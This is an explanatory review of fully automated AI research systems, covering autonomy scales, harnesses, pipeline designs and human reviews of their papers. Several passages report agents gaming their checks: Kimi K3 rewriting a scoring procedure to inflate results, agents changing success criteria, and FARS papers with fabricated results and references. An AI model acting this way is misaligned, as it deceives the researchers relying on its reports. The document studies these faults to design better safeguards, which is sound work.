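# Fully Automated AI Scientists: Feasibility, Compute Costs and the Human Role

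## What a fully automated AI scientist is

A fully automated AI scientist is a computer system that takes a research direction and returns finished research without human intervention. It chooses a question, reads the literature, plans an experiment, runs it, analyses the data, writes a paper and reviews the result. Systems that do all of this appeared in 2024, most of them working on machine learning (the branch of computing in which programs learn from data). Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that a single public deployment of their system produced 166 complete papers.

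The term "AI scientist" covers any system built on AI models that carries out several stages of research, while "end-to-end" means the system carries out every stage, from the question to the finished paper. King (2026), who led the work on the early robot scientist Adam, uses "AI scientist" more strictly in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserving it for systems that form hypotheses, test them, and revise them based on the results. By that definition, a program that writes a research paper may not qualify if its results don't affect what it does next.

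The boundaries between stages of research are partly conventional. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives seven steps for machine learning: idea, hypothesis, experimental design, datasets, experiments, interpretation and report. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a literature search near the beginning and an automated peer review at the end. For mathematics, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. Understanding here means grasping why a proof works and which idea in it is new. The machine-learning lists have no equivalent step, and a pipeline can produce a correct paper that no person has understood.

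Many useful scientific AI systems do far less than this. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, has supplied predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. It is a tool because people chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success, and the program does one stage. An assistant covers more stages, such as searching papers and writing analysis code, but a person directs it and carries the output of each stage into the next. An unattended system passes the output along itself. The degree of automation is a poor guide to the quality of the work.

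### How much autonomy

King grades autonomy from 0 to 5 according to how far people intervene.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Runs calculations and searches on explicit request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result |
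| 2: workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: closed loop | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a preset question | Set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
| 4: research programme | Forms subsidiary questions, tests hypotheses and reports conclusions within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
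| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Stay out of the discovery process |

The scale measures only human intervention. As King points out, a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

Other scales rate the same system differently, so a level number means little unless its scale is known. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) places The AI Scientist, built by Lu and colleagues, at L4, the top of its scale, because L4 there means that results feed back into the next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also uses levels L0 to L4 but places the system at L2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", and reserves the higher levels for systems whose output is credible without routine human checking.

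The systems that their builders call fully automated reach Level 4 at most on King's table, because people still set the scope, budget and tools. FARS ran without intervention, but its builders had given it nine starting topics, limited it to AI research, fixed a compute budget for each project and supplied a cluster of 160 GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models). Lu and colleagues specified the research area, then filtered the outputs by hand before submitting three papers to a workshop.

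Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three decisions that people often lump together when they call research "automated": setting the research area, forming a specific question within it, and selecting which outputs to show. He tried to have a person set only the area, in a sentence or two, and he reported all five of his final runs. He still set limits of twelve hours for a first draft, two more hours for answering the review, and twenty dollars for consulting a second model.

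When Fujimura's instructions named computer science as the field, one development run produced fifteen candidate questions, none of them about a societal problem. He then removed the field and added a hint about societal problems and open data. In the next run, with the same model, fourteen of fifteen candidates were about such problems. This was not a controlled comparison, because other parts of the instructions changed too, but the size of the shift suggests that the sentence or two setting the scope matters a good deal.

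*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) may describe the least human input on record. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave agents a scope, which could be as wide as a whole field, along with access to papers and software, one machine, four paid subscriptions and a standing instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Every earlier system they surveyed had at least one of the following: a problem that people chose, a search space or dataset that people built, an objective that a program could score, a fixed stopping point, or a person correcting the science. In their own runs, people provided only the scope, the resources, rules about process and general editorial requests.

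### Agents, harnesses and two kinds of compute

Most current AI scientists are built on language models, which predict the next token in a text. A token is the unit of text a model processes, and on average it is roughly three quarters of an English word. In Liu's example, "unbelievable" may split into "un", "believ" and "able".

On its own, such a model can only produce text. To do research it needs a harness, the program that runs the model, gives it tools and records what happens. For example, when the model writes a request for a literature search in an agreed format, the harness recognises the request, runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input. The model then continues writing from there. Repeating this loop turns a text predictor into an agent, which can act over many steps. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) says a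 harness must have four elements: the loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what enters and leaves the context, and controls such as limits and verification.

A research project easily outgrows the model's context, so the harness has to determine what carries over from one step to the next. The choice of harness can change the result. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its ordinary web interface, gave a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas, a harness in which one agent writes proofs and another referees them, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Gusev and Bernal Neira, by contrast, spent months building their own research tools, concluded that the added structure mostly got in the way, and did better with the standard harnesses that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A measured failure therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and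 changing either may remove it.

A swarm is many agents working on one problem or field at the same time. Gusev and Bernal Neira did not count their agents exactly, but judging from their logs, thousands took part across all the runs.

Agents use two kinds of compute. Inference compute runs the models that do the thinking and writing. Experimental compute runs the experiments themselves, such as training a small test model to see whether an idea works. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had to separate the two to measure research taste, which it defines as skill at picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It allowed each contestant 40 hours of compute on a single H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI research, and did not count the tokens a model spent deciding how to use those hours.

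The distinction matters for forecasts as well as budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate inputs to AI research, because a shortage of either could hold progress back. A laboratory with ten thousand capable agents and nowhere to test their ideas might learn little more than one with a hundred. Much of the economics of automated research depends on how far clever planning can make up for missing experiments, which is an empirical question. The problem hardly arises in pure mathematics, where a proof may need no experiments.

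### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about AI oversight use the phrases human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" inconsistently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test to distinguish them. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can stop or change it. The paper compares the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

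If a system drafts a plan for an expensive experiment and must wait for a researcher to approve it, the researcher is in the loop. If the system sends the researcher the plan and starts an hour later unless told otherwise, the researcher is on the loop. The distinction depends on whether the system needs approval to start, not on how carefully the researcher reviews the plan.

A person can be in the loop for some of a system's decisions and outside it for others. Nobody intervened while FARS was producing its papers, but its builders required human review before any paper was released publicly. Baum and Laux add that, for oversight to be useful, a person in the loop also needs the information, ability and authority to intervene effectively.

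### Why computational fields came first

Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. In the 1980s BACON, a family of programs, rediscovered forms of well-known scientific laws by searching numerical data for ratios and products that stayed constant. In 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, so a program could gather new observations as well as analyse old ones. In the 2000s Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own robotics, though people had designed its model of the organism, its assays and its range of possible hypotheses in advance. Its successor, Eve, searched for drug candidates and became the pattern for today's self-driving laboratories. Systems based on language models began with *The AI Scientist* (2024), the name of both a paper and the program it describes. People had to supply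 the program with a code template for each kind of experiment until a 2025 version removed that requirement.

Lu and colleagues say they chose machine learning for The AI Scientist because its experiments need only a computer, whereas Adam needed a robot for every experiment. A machine learning experiment is a program, so an agent that can write the code can also run it, read the error message, fix the fault and try again within minutes, without any physical lab work. Tang and colleagues add that the field has shared benchmarks, which are standard tests whose scores let anyone compare a new method with an old one. The work also follows a fairly standard sequence, which suits a pipeline. The people building AI scientists are mostly AI researchers, who gain directly if the machine improves AI.

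Mathematics has a different advantage because, as Liu notes, correctness is objective in principle and there is no physical noise. Proof assistants such as Lean can also check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, while working with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it as a Lean formalization, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note.

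A person worked with the model on that proof, so it was not the product of a fully automated AI scientist. Liu's own systems are designed for only two of his six stages, problem solving and verification. AI's greatest successes in mathematics have come in the middle stages of research. Systems for machine learning research have gone further in connecting all the stages, but their results so far are more modest.

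Quick checks have limits in both machine learning and mathematics. A benchmark score can show that a method beat its rivals, but not that the question was worth asking. Lean can verify that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the paper's claim. In a physical laboratory, even the basic check is slow and uses up materials, and a wrong command can damage the equipment.

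Whether research can be fully automated therefore depends partly on the field and partly on how reliable the system is. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research community's roadmap, argues that the main constraint is the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust. So the first question is whether an unattended system can produce sound research, and in which fields. The second is how much it costs, both for a single run and for the problems that now receive very large budgets.

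Researchers disagree about which decisions a person should keep. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect researchers to remain central to framing problems, exercising critical judgment and answering for the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that their involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait. They also ended up with more results than they could check, and estimated that a full review would take months.

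## How a system turns a research direction into a paper

Most AI scientists divide a project into stages and pass files from one stage to the next. FARS is a good example because Tang and colleagues describe the checks at every stage, and the system committed its proposals, plans, code, logs and drafts to a public repository as it ran. Different agents handle each of its four stages and communicate through a shared workspace of files rather than one long conversation, so a later agent or a person can open any file an earlier agent left.

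| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Failures the design guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | A seed topic, open-access papers, public code | A proposal built around one hypothesis | Weak ideas; experiments the system cannot run |
| Planning | The proposal, and the set-ups of related studies | A machine-readable list of experiments and steps | Rushing the whole study in one pass; stopping early |
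| Experiment | The plan | Code, logs and results in fixed locations | Drifting from the plan; declaring success on incomplete results |
| Writing | All the files from the earlier stages | A paper whose claims link to evidence | Claims and numbers with no experiment behind them |

### One project through FARS

The public deployment started from nine seed topics, each described in one sentence. They included world models, memory in AI agents, and continual learning (training a model on new data without losing what it already knows). The agents could also choose topics outside this list. Of the 166 papers, 72 fell under the seed topics and 94 under others. The largest new group was AI safety and alignment, with 13 papers.

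A hypothetical project might start with the topic of memory in AI agents. A lead agent searches papers and code and builds a small library with three layers: the full texts, summaries from a summarization agent, and a survey of the field. It then drafts several candidate directions based on gaps in the survey. One might be to test whether agents perform better if they delete notes they have not used for a while. A peer discussion agent argues against the candidates to eliminate weak ones early. The lead agent then turns one of the remaining directions into a proposal with a single hypothesis, a method, an experimental design and criteria for success. An evaluation agent accepts the proposal, rejects it or sends it back for revision.

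The system works alone, so the proposed experiments must not require human annotation. The note-deletion idea qualifies if an existing benchmark can score it, but not if people have to rate the agent's memory.

If drafts repeatedly fail the quality gate, a "circuit breaker" picks the best one available so that the loop cannot run forever. An unattended system needs something like this, but it lets a proposal go ahead without ever satisfying the evaluation agent, and every proposal that goes ahead takes a full project's worth of work.

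In the planning stage, an agent reads the proposal, looks at how related studies set up their experiments, and writes a plan in JSON, a text format that other programs can parse. Each entry in the plan lists ordered steps, with instructions an agent can execute, and belongs to one of five categories: environment configuration, baseline experiments, main experiments, effectiveness evaluation and analysis experiments. For the invented project, the system would install the software, run an agent that keeps all its notes (the baseline, or point of comparison), run one that deletes old notes, and check whether deletion helped. The system would run analysis experiments, such as testing how long an agent should keep a note, only if deletion helped.

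Tang and colleagues designed the plan around two problems with language models on long tasks, both taken from a 2025 Anthropic engineering post. The models tend to attempt everything in a single pass, and they often declare a task complete after a shallow attempt. A program therefore checks the plan's format, required fields, category names and ordering, and returns any errors to the planning agent. These checks can confirm that the plan has a baseline in the right place, but not that a specialist would accept that baseline.

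During the experiment stage, the harness holds the plan and releases one item at a time. For each item, the experiment agent inspects the computing environment and writes an execution plan. A separate reviewing agent compares the execution plan with the proposal and sends it back until it matches. The experiment agent then runs the work with full use of its tools and assesses its own result, while ordinary code checks that all the expected outputs exist. These roles are separate because an agent that both runs an experiment and reports on it can add tests nobody asked for or change the criteria for success, and those changes are hard to spot later.

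The system then runs the effectiveness evaluation. If deleting notes made no difference, it skips the analysis experiments and writes up a negative result, which Tang and colleagues count as a legitimate paper. Skipping the experiments saves compute. It probably also removes the opportunity to keep running follow-up analyses until one looks favourable, a familiar temptation in human research.

Machine learning software breaks easily when versions conflict, so FARS gives agents a base installation they can't modify, along with stored copies of common models and datasets. Agents also have a reference library covering 19 categories of research practice, because language models tend to identify a tool's purpose correctly but use outdated commands. The system saves each task as soon as it finishes, so a crash on the second day of a run does not destroy the first day's results.

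In the writing stage, an analysis agent first audits the files and draws up a blueprint that links each central claim to its supporting experiments, the result files, and the relevant literature. A writing agent then drafts the paper section by section from the blueprint. The system produces plots by running scripts on saved results, checks the numbers in the text against the source files, and looks for overstated claims. Deciding what the evidence supports before drafting makes the writing agent less likely to add unsupported claims to fill out a paragraph.

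Despite these safeguards, human reviewers with access to the logs and code reported fabricated results in some of the papers. Tang and colleagues don't report a run without the safeguards, so we can't tell from their deployment how many such errors they prevented.

*ScientistCrew* (2026) links claims to evidence more closely, but its task is narrower. The system starts from a finished code repository and a brief, and only writes the paper. In its release run, 93 agent sessions produced a four-page paper in 130 minutes. All 107 of the paper's tagged numbers could be recomputed from the results file, and the system had fetched all 17 references. These checks guard strongly against invented numbers, but they don't detect badly designed experiments.

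### From code templates to a tree of experiments

FARS mostly proceeds linearly, from one hypothesis to one set of planned experiments. The first version of The AI Scientist was even more linear. Lu and colleagues gave it a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and the system proposed variations. It scored its ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searched a literature database to discard any that looked too similar to published work. It then planned up to five experiments and ran them in order, with a coding assistant editing the program. If an experiment crashed, the assistant could try up to four more times to fix it.

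A template gives the first experiment working code to start from, but it also keeps the research close to what that code does. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the system, says the next version can investigate any broadly defined topic in AI research. That version writes its own starting code. Because it has no working program to fall back on, a single sequence of attempts could easily fail, so the system searches a tree of experiments instead.

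Each node of the tree is one attempt at an experiment and contains its plan, script, results, plots and any error messages.

1. A model writes a short plan and a program for the experiment, and the system runs the program immediately, for at most an hour.
2. If the program crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and stores the error message.
3. If the program finishes, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images looks for faults such as missing labels or misleading axes. A node with faulty plots also counts as buggy.
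4. The system selects several nodes to extend. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise it picks a working node that a model judges most promising from the performance figures, the course of training and the plots.
5. Each selected node gets a child, which is either a repaired version or an attempted improvement. The children run in parallel, and the system returns to step 2.

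The system repeats this search in four stages: building a prototype, tuning the settings, carrying out the main research plan, and running ablations. An ablation removes one component of a method to see how much that component contributes. The prototype stage ends when a basic version runs. Tuning ends when training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets. The other two stages end when their compute budget runs out. After each stage, a model chooses the most promising node at the end of a branch, and that node becomes the root of the next tree. A whole project takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

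Because the search is a tree, a mistake in the code ruins only one branch rather than the whole project. Lu and colleagues also found that larger trees led to papers with higher scores from their automated reviewer. But repeatedly choosing the best of many attempts favours lucky ones. Some nodes therefore repeat an experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's chance elements, and other nodes average the results and measure their spread. These precautions may not have been enough. In *The Agentic Scientist*, which describes a successor from the same company, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) write that the earlier systems' loose assessment of how ideas were implemented could lead to weak validation and overfitting, meaning results that hold only on the data used to select them.

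### Starting from a published method

Unlike FARS and The AI Scientist, which have to find a question, *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) starts with a research problem, the best published method for it and that method's code. The system aims to beat that method and write a paper about how it did so.

Nearly every stage uses the same loop. One agent produces something, a critic accepts it, discards it or asks for changes, and another agent makes the changes, up to a fixed number of rounds. The system begins by listing the limitations of the published method, generating ideas to address them and ranking those ideas by novelty. It then reproduces the published results on a small part of the benchmark and tests the top ideas there. It drops ideas that clearly lose, does more engineering on those that show promise, and moves those that consistently win to the full benchmark. Later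 rounds combine ideas developed from the records of earlier successes and failures with ideas from the original list, so that the search does not narrow too early to variations on its first few attempts.

Once at least one idea beats the published method, the system picks the best one, runs ablations, and removes the parts that don't help. It then drafts a paper and submits it to a simulated peer review. If the score falls below a threshold, one agent plans extra experiments to answer the criticisms and another runs them. A final reviewing agent can send the project back for a better idea, but the system keeps the new version only if its results beat the old version's.

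ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems, all taken from papers at leading machine learning conferences. The average relative improvement was 25.2 percent, but the median was 7.7 percent because a minority of large gains pulled the average up. On one problem, about how programs split text into tokens, Nam and colleagues fed the system's winning method back in as the new baseline. The system improved on its own work twice, by 9.6 percent and then 8.2 percent.

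A published baseline gives the critic a concrete comparison. Checking whether a new method beats the old one on a benchmark is much easier than judging whether a proposal is worth pursuing, which FARS has to settle by argument between agents. But relying on a baseline also narrows the research. ScientistTwo writes a paper only when it has an improvement to report, so it has no equivalent of the negative results in FARS. It also uses full-benchmark results both to choose the winning idea and to report its performance, so some of the smaller gains may be partly due to selection.

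### A scope and an instruction not to stop

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their system a scope, resources and a standing instruction to keep making progress, rather than a pipeline. The scopes ranged from quantum interior-point methods (optimization algorithms that would run on quantum computers) applied to sparse problems, to the whole of mixed-integer nonlinear programming, a branch of optimization in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

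The advice is to give the agents every resource that might plausibly help, because pre-selecting builds in the researcher's guesses about what will matter. In most runs, the agents assembled their own collection of papers before starting research. The main prompt instructed them to make substantial, original and correct contributions, to keep negative results and small findings, and to treat a publishable result as a milestone rather than a reason to stop.

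The prompt's one firm rule about checking was that a fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and the agents had to correct any error it found, in old results as well as new ones. The prompt also called for the strongest verification the field allows, such as a formal proof for a mathematical claim or an independent computation for a numerical one. Gusev and Bernal Neira often had one company's model check the work of the other company's model, because a model is more likely to miss errors that come from its own blind spots.

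FARS treats the paper as its unit of production. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, the agents first filled a repository with notes, and papers came later, only on request. The two researchers chose topics to write up from the agents' recommendations. They roughly estimate that writing a paper used more tokens than obtaining its results, partly because five fresh reviewers examined each stage of a draft, and this cycle repeated until no major issue remained.

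Within a few weeks the agents had material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas. Twenty-two are complete drafts, nine are covered together in one long summary, and 14 exist only as notes. Thirty-seven of the 45 are on optimization, with 22 in mixed-integer nonlinear programming and 15 in quantum interior-point methods. Another four are on molecular thermodynamics, two on transport theory, and two on aggregation kinetics (how particles clump together and break apart). For a sixth area, catalysis, the agents proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments, but no one has carried any of them out.

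Most of the claimed advances are of ordinary size, such as replacing a general bound with an exact one for a particular class of problems. A few are bolder. One draft disproves a published conjecture in optimization, with a Lean proof of the main result, and a set of notes identifies two errors in a posted analysis of a quantum algorithm. These are still "potential papers" because Gusev and Bernal Neira have reviewed only part of the output, though they found no major scientific error in that part.

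### The dispute over structure

Gusev and Bernal Neira think their earlier research tools failed because of their engineered structure. None of those tools got far enough to be worth judging, but the bare procedure gave results within a day. They see this as a case of the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods that use more computing power tend to beat carefully designed ones.

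The experience shows that elaborate tooling isn't necessary for producing a large body of plausible theoretical research. It is weaker evidence that structure does harm, because several things changed at once. With the old tools, a person directed the research and checked each result before work moved on, and the new procedure removed both the tools and the person. Most of the output also came from models newer than those available when the tool-building began, although some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public since July 2026. The new procedure also kept some structure, including fresh reviewers, a fixed cycle for revising papers and two commercial harnesses that took a good deal of engineering to build.

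*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes a system that made an agent follow the scientific method: state a hypothesis, predict a number, write the code, test it, and reconcile the result with the prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a radically different way to see the problem. The system wrote a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA. The program outscored a standard tool and ran eleven times faster.

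Smith then tested the system's parts, following a plan he had fixed in advance. He compared ten versions of the loop with a simple baseline: asking the same model for independent solutions and keeping the best. Seven of the ten failed to beat the baseline. The full system did worse than the baseline while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best performer was a minimal prompt containing only the problem, the required interface and the previous attempt.

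This is good evidence that writing out the steps of the scientific method can add nothing when a program can easily score every attempt. But it comes from only one researcher and one task. The score also measured how well the DNA programs worked, not whether a written account of them was accurate, so it could not have shown any benefit from a pipeline's checks on citations or overclaiming. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) covers a wider range of research tasks, and its results also favour simplicity. With the same model, a minimal harness beat Claude Code (62.2 percent) and the feature-rich Hermes Agent (64.6 percent). Every harness scored lower with weaker models.

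The Agentic Scientist is more tightly organized than its predecessors. It begins with a task specification that includes a starting program and a program for scoring candidates. Several workers then explore ideas in parallel. In each cycle, an ideation agent writes a contract containing a testable hypothesis, a plan and a list of criteria. This agent can read the files but not run experiments. An execution agent then carries out the contract within a fixed number of evaluations. Meeting all the criteria completes the contract, but a new program replaces the worker's current best only if it is correct and scores higher, so an idea can be tested fairly without being adopted.

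Workers share conclusions between cycles. After the search, the system runs baselines and ablations on the winning program and writes the paper, mapping each claim to its source. An auditing agent compares every draft with the data. The system can draft its own simple task specifications but may fail on larger ones. People prepared the five tasks in its main evaluation.

Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomy depends on this orchestration layer as well as on the underlying model. Their comparison of 70 runs cannot show what the layer contributes, because every run used it. They varied the model and the coding harness inside the system across the five tasks. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, and no harness was best throughout. OpenCode, for example, came last with GPT-5.6 Sol and first with Opus 5.

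Two further experiments do alter the layer. In both, the only task was to improve the training of a small mathematical language model, with three runs per setting. Two workers matched the best score of one worker in less than half the time, while four brought no further improvement. Cutting off the workers' shared memory slowed the search, but the final scores were close and did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Coordination apparently saved time on this task. It is unclear whether it made the research more reliable, and the main text reports no run with the whole layer removed.

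In two of three runs on the same task with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed the scoring procedure, for instance by taking a majority vote over several answers where the original test allowed one. This raised the score without improving the training. No criterion covered the change, so neither the evaluator nor the list of criteria flagged it, and Lange and colleagues found it by inspecting the programs. Adding a criterion is easy once someone has thought of the loophole.

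*YouRA* (2026) offers stronger evidence for structure because it tests a research system with major parts removed one at a time. These were its access to tools, its procedure for learning from failed experiments, its permanent record of hypotheses and evidence, and the independent controller that determines when it moves on. Removing any one of them significantly lowered the overall score across 30 combinations of model and task. Soundness and significance fell more than clarity and novelty, so the structure seems to have improved the research's validity as well as its readability. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, removing either the record or the controller left the system below both rival systems it was compared with. However, these models date from late 2025, and a stronger model may need less help keeping track of its work.

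*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar benefit. When an experiment fails, its system considers several possible causes instead of settling on the first explanation. This produced more working experiments and real measurements than simpler approaches, but the papers still fell short of a strict conference standard.

Nam and colleagues tested parts of ScientistTwo separately, and their results suggest that the purpose of each part matters. The method section matched the code in 38 of 49 papers without an agent to compare the two, and in all 49 with it. Another agent eliminated the 19 references, out of about 1,800, that had failed verification. Some improvement was to be expected because the audit counted the same faults that these agents were built to fix, but the experiment does show that a check designed for a specific fault can remove it.

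The simulated peer review had a less straightforward effect. After one round of criticism and extra experiments, an automated reviewer that was not used in developing the system accepted 73.5 percent of the papers, up from 49.0 percent, so this round seems to have improved them. A second round raised acceptance by the system's own reviewer from 79.6 to 93.9 percent, but acceptance by the outside reviewer fell to 69.4 percent, so the second round may mostly have tailored the papers to the system's own reviewer.

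Comparing the systems' published results would not settle the dispute because, as *Scientist World* (2026) notes, such scores reflect the model and its harness together. FARS, ScientistTwo and the swarm also differ in their models, tasks, budgets and criteria for a finished result. A fair test, which none of these studies includes, would give one current model the same open-ended question and budget twice, once inside a full pipeline and once with only a standing instruction. Experts would then judge the results blind.

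So far, there is little evidence that steps telling a strong model how to think are useful, at least where a program can score the attempts. There is more evidence for keeping records that outlast the model's context and for checks by an agent that did not do the work. *YouRA*'s procedure for learning from failure is a partial exception, since it guides the agent's reasoning and still helped, though on older models. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who removed the most structure, kept the fresh reviewers.

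## How good the finished papers are

Reviews of AI-written papers depend a good deal on which papers the reviewers see. Lu and colleagues submitted three hand-picked papers to a workshop, which accepted one. Tang and colleagues had human reviewers assess 140 of their system's 166 papers, and the reviewers rated most of them well below the standard of a leading conference. ScientistTwo, which works on problems that already have a published method to improve on, has received the most favourable human reviews so far. Most of this evidence comes from models that stronger ones have since replaced.

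### Three papers at a workshop

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focuses on the limits of deep learning and welcomes negative results. Its organizers agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that an AI system had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones.

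One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45 percent of submissions, making it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass this kind of review. It reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues had decided in advance to withdraw their papers whatever the outcome, because the field had no agreed standards for AI-written work. The other two papers did not meet the acceptance threshold.

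The bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. One success in three is therefore not impressive, although three papers are too few to estimate a rate. People also filtered the system's output at each stage, keeping ideas that fitted the theme, code that ran and did what the idea required, and manuscripts with correct formatting, but they did not edit the papers. The experiment therefore shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it would do so unaided. Researchers on the team read the three papers and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

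### The automated reviewer

People can't read hundreds of generated papers every time someone changes a system, so Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer, a model that scores the papers. It follows the review guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. The model writes five reviews of each paper. Each review scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and gives a decision. The model then acts as area chair, the person who weighs the referees' reports, and makes a final decision based on all five reviews.

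Lu and colleagues measured the accuracy of their automated reviewer on two sets of papers with known ICLR decisions. The first set dated from 2017 to 2024 and may have been in the model's training data. The second came from 2025, after the training data ended. They compared the results with those of human reviewers in a 2021 experiment, in which two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same submissions.

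The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages how often the reviewer accepts papers that the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. Flipping a coin would score about 50 percent.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
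| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

On this measure the automated reviewer matches human reviewers, but it makes the opposite mistakes. It accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected, whereas one human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The automated reviewer's tendency to accept weak papers is a serious problem for judging AI scientists, whose papers are mostly weak. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and 10 deserve acceptance. At its error rates for 2025, the reviewer would accept about 8 of those 10 and about 47 of the other 90, so roughly six in seven of its acceptances would be mistakes.

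A lenient judge can still rank papers, and Lu and colleagues mostly used theirs for comparisons. They ran The AI Scientist with a range of models and found that newer models produced higher-scoring papers. Papers from the latest models they tried came close to borderline for a workshop. Scores also rose with the compute used for each paper. Both trends are probably real, but the judging model reads only the paper, so some of the improvement may come from more polished writing rather than better research.

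### A whole deployment under review

Tang and colleagues set out to show the full range of FARS's output, including failures. They advertised for volunteer reviewers, received 583 applications and chose 88 people with reviewing experience. Fifty-five of them delivered reviews between 21 March and 12 April 2026. Reviewers picked papers in their own areas, with a limit of three reviewers per paper. They could open each paper's code, logs and raw results, and the instructions required them to check the paper's claims against those files.

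The reviewers used the ICLR scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The rubric was more lenient than a conference's because it did not penalize papers for being short and counted a careful negative result as a full contribution. Two members of the FARS team are listed as reviewers, so the panel was not wholly independent.

The 282 valid reviews had a mean score of 3.17 and a median of 2. Just over half of the scores were 0 or 2, 31.2 percent were 4, 17.7 percent were 6, and none were 8 or 10.

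Of the 140 papers, 16 (11.4 percent) reached the threshold, an average review score of 6. That figure overstates the papers' quality, because 14 of the 16 had only one review. Of the 95 papers with two or more reviews, only 2 reached the threshold.

The gap is largely arithmetic. No reviewer gave a score above 6, so a paper could average 6 only if all its reviewers gave it a 6. If each review had an independent 17.7 percent chance of being a 6, a paper with one review would average 6 about one time in six, a paper with two reviews about one time in 32, and a paper with three about one time in 180. Papers with a single review did better than this calculation predicts. Fourteen of those 45 papers, or 31 percent, got a 6, while only 15 percent of the reviews of other papers were 6s. Reviewers chose what to read, so some of these papers may have been stronger, but a second review might well have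 brought the average for many of them below 6.

Two in 95 is a strict count, however, because a single 4 rules a paper out. Several FARS papers were evidently close to publishable by the study's own rubric. Tang and colleagues highlight three papers that scored 6, 6 and 4. One tested whether correcting a language model's bias towards certain positions in its input would explain the gains from a technique called Attention Sorting, and found that it did not. Reviewers liked the clear negative result.

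Reviewers rated the papers' presentation highest, at an average of 2.46 on a scale of 1 to 4, followed by soundness at 2.15 and contribution at 2.00. The overall score correlated most strongly with contribution (0.74), compared with 0.45 for presentation.

Reviewers recorded integrity problems, such as invented results or references, in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9 percent). These problems were concentrated in the weakest work, appearing in 43.5 percent of reviews that gave a score of 0 and 2 percent of reviews that gave a 6.

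Tang and colleagues also ran the papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI reviewing tool. It gave 165 FARS papers a mean score of 5.00, nearly two points above the average that human reviewers gave the papers they read, but only 1.8 percent scored 6 or higher. Because the tool's scores cluster just below that threshold, there is no simple way to convert them into human scores. The tool ranked FARS above six earlier systems, whose means ranged from 2.29 for the first version of The AI Scientist to 4.13 for DeepScientist.

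### Several systems on the same tasks

The papers in that ranking came from different systems working on different problems. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) avoided that difficulty by giving six systems the same eight assignments. Each assignment was a paper that had won an award in 2025 at ICML, a third leading conference, reduced to a specification of its hypotheses, experiments and measures. Each system then had to carry out the research and write it up.

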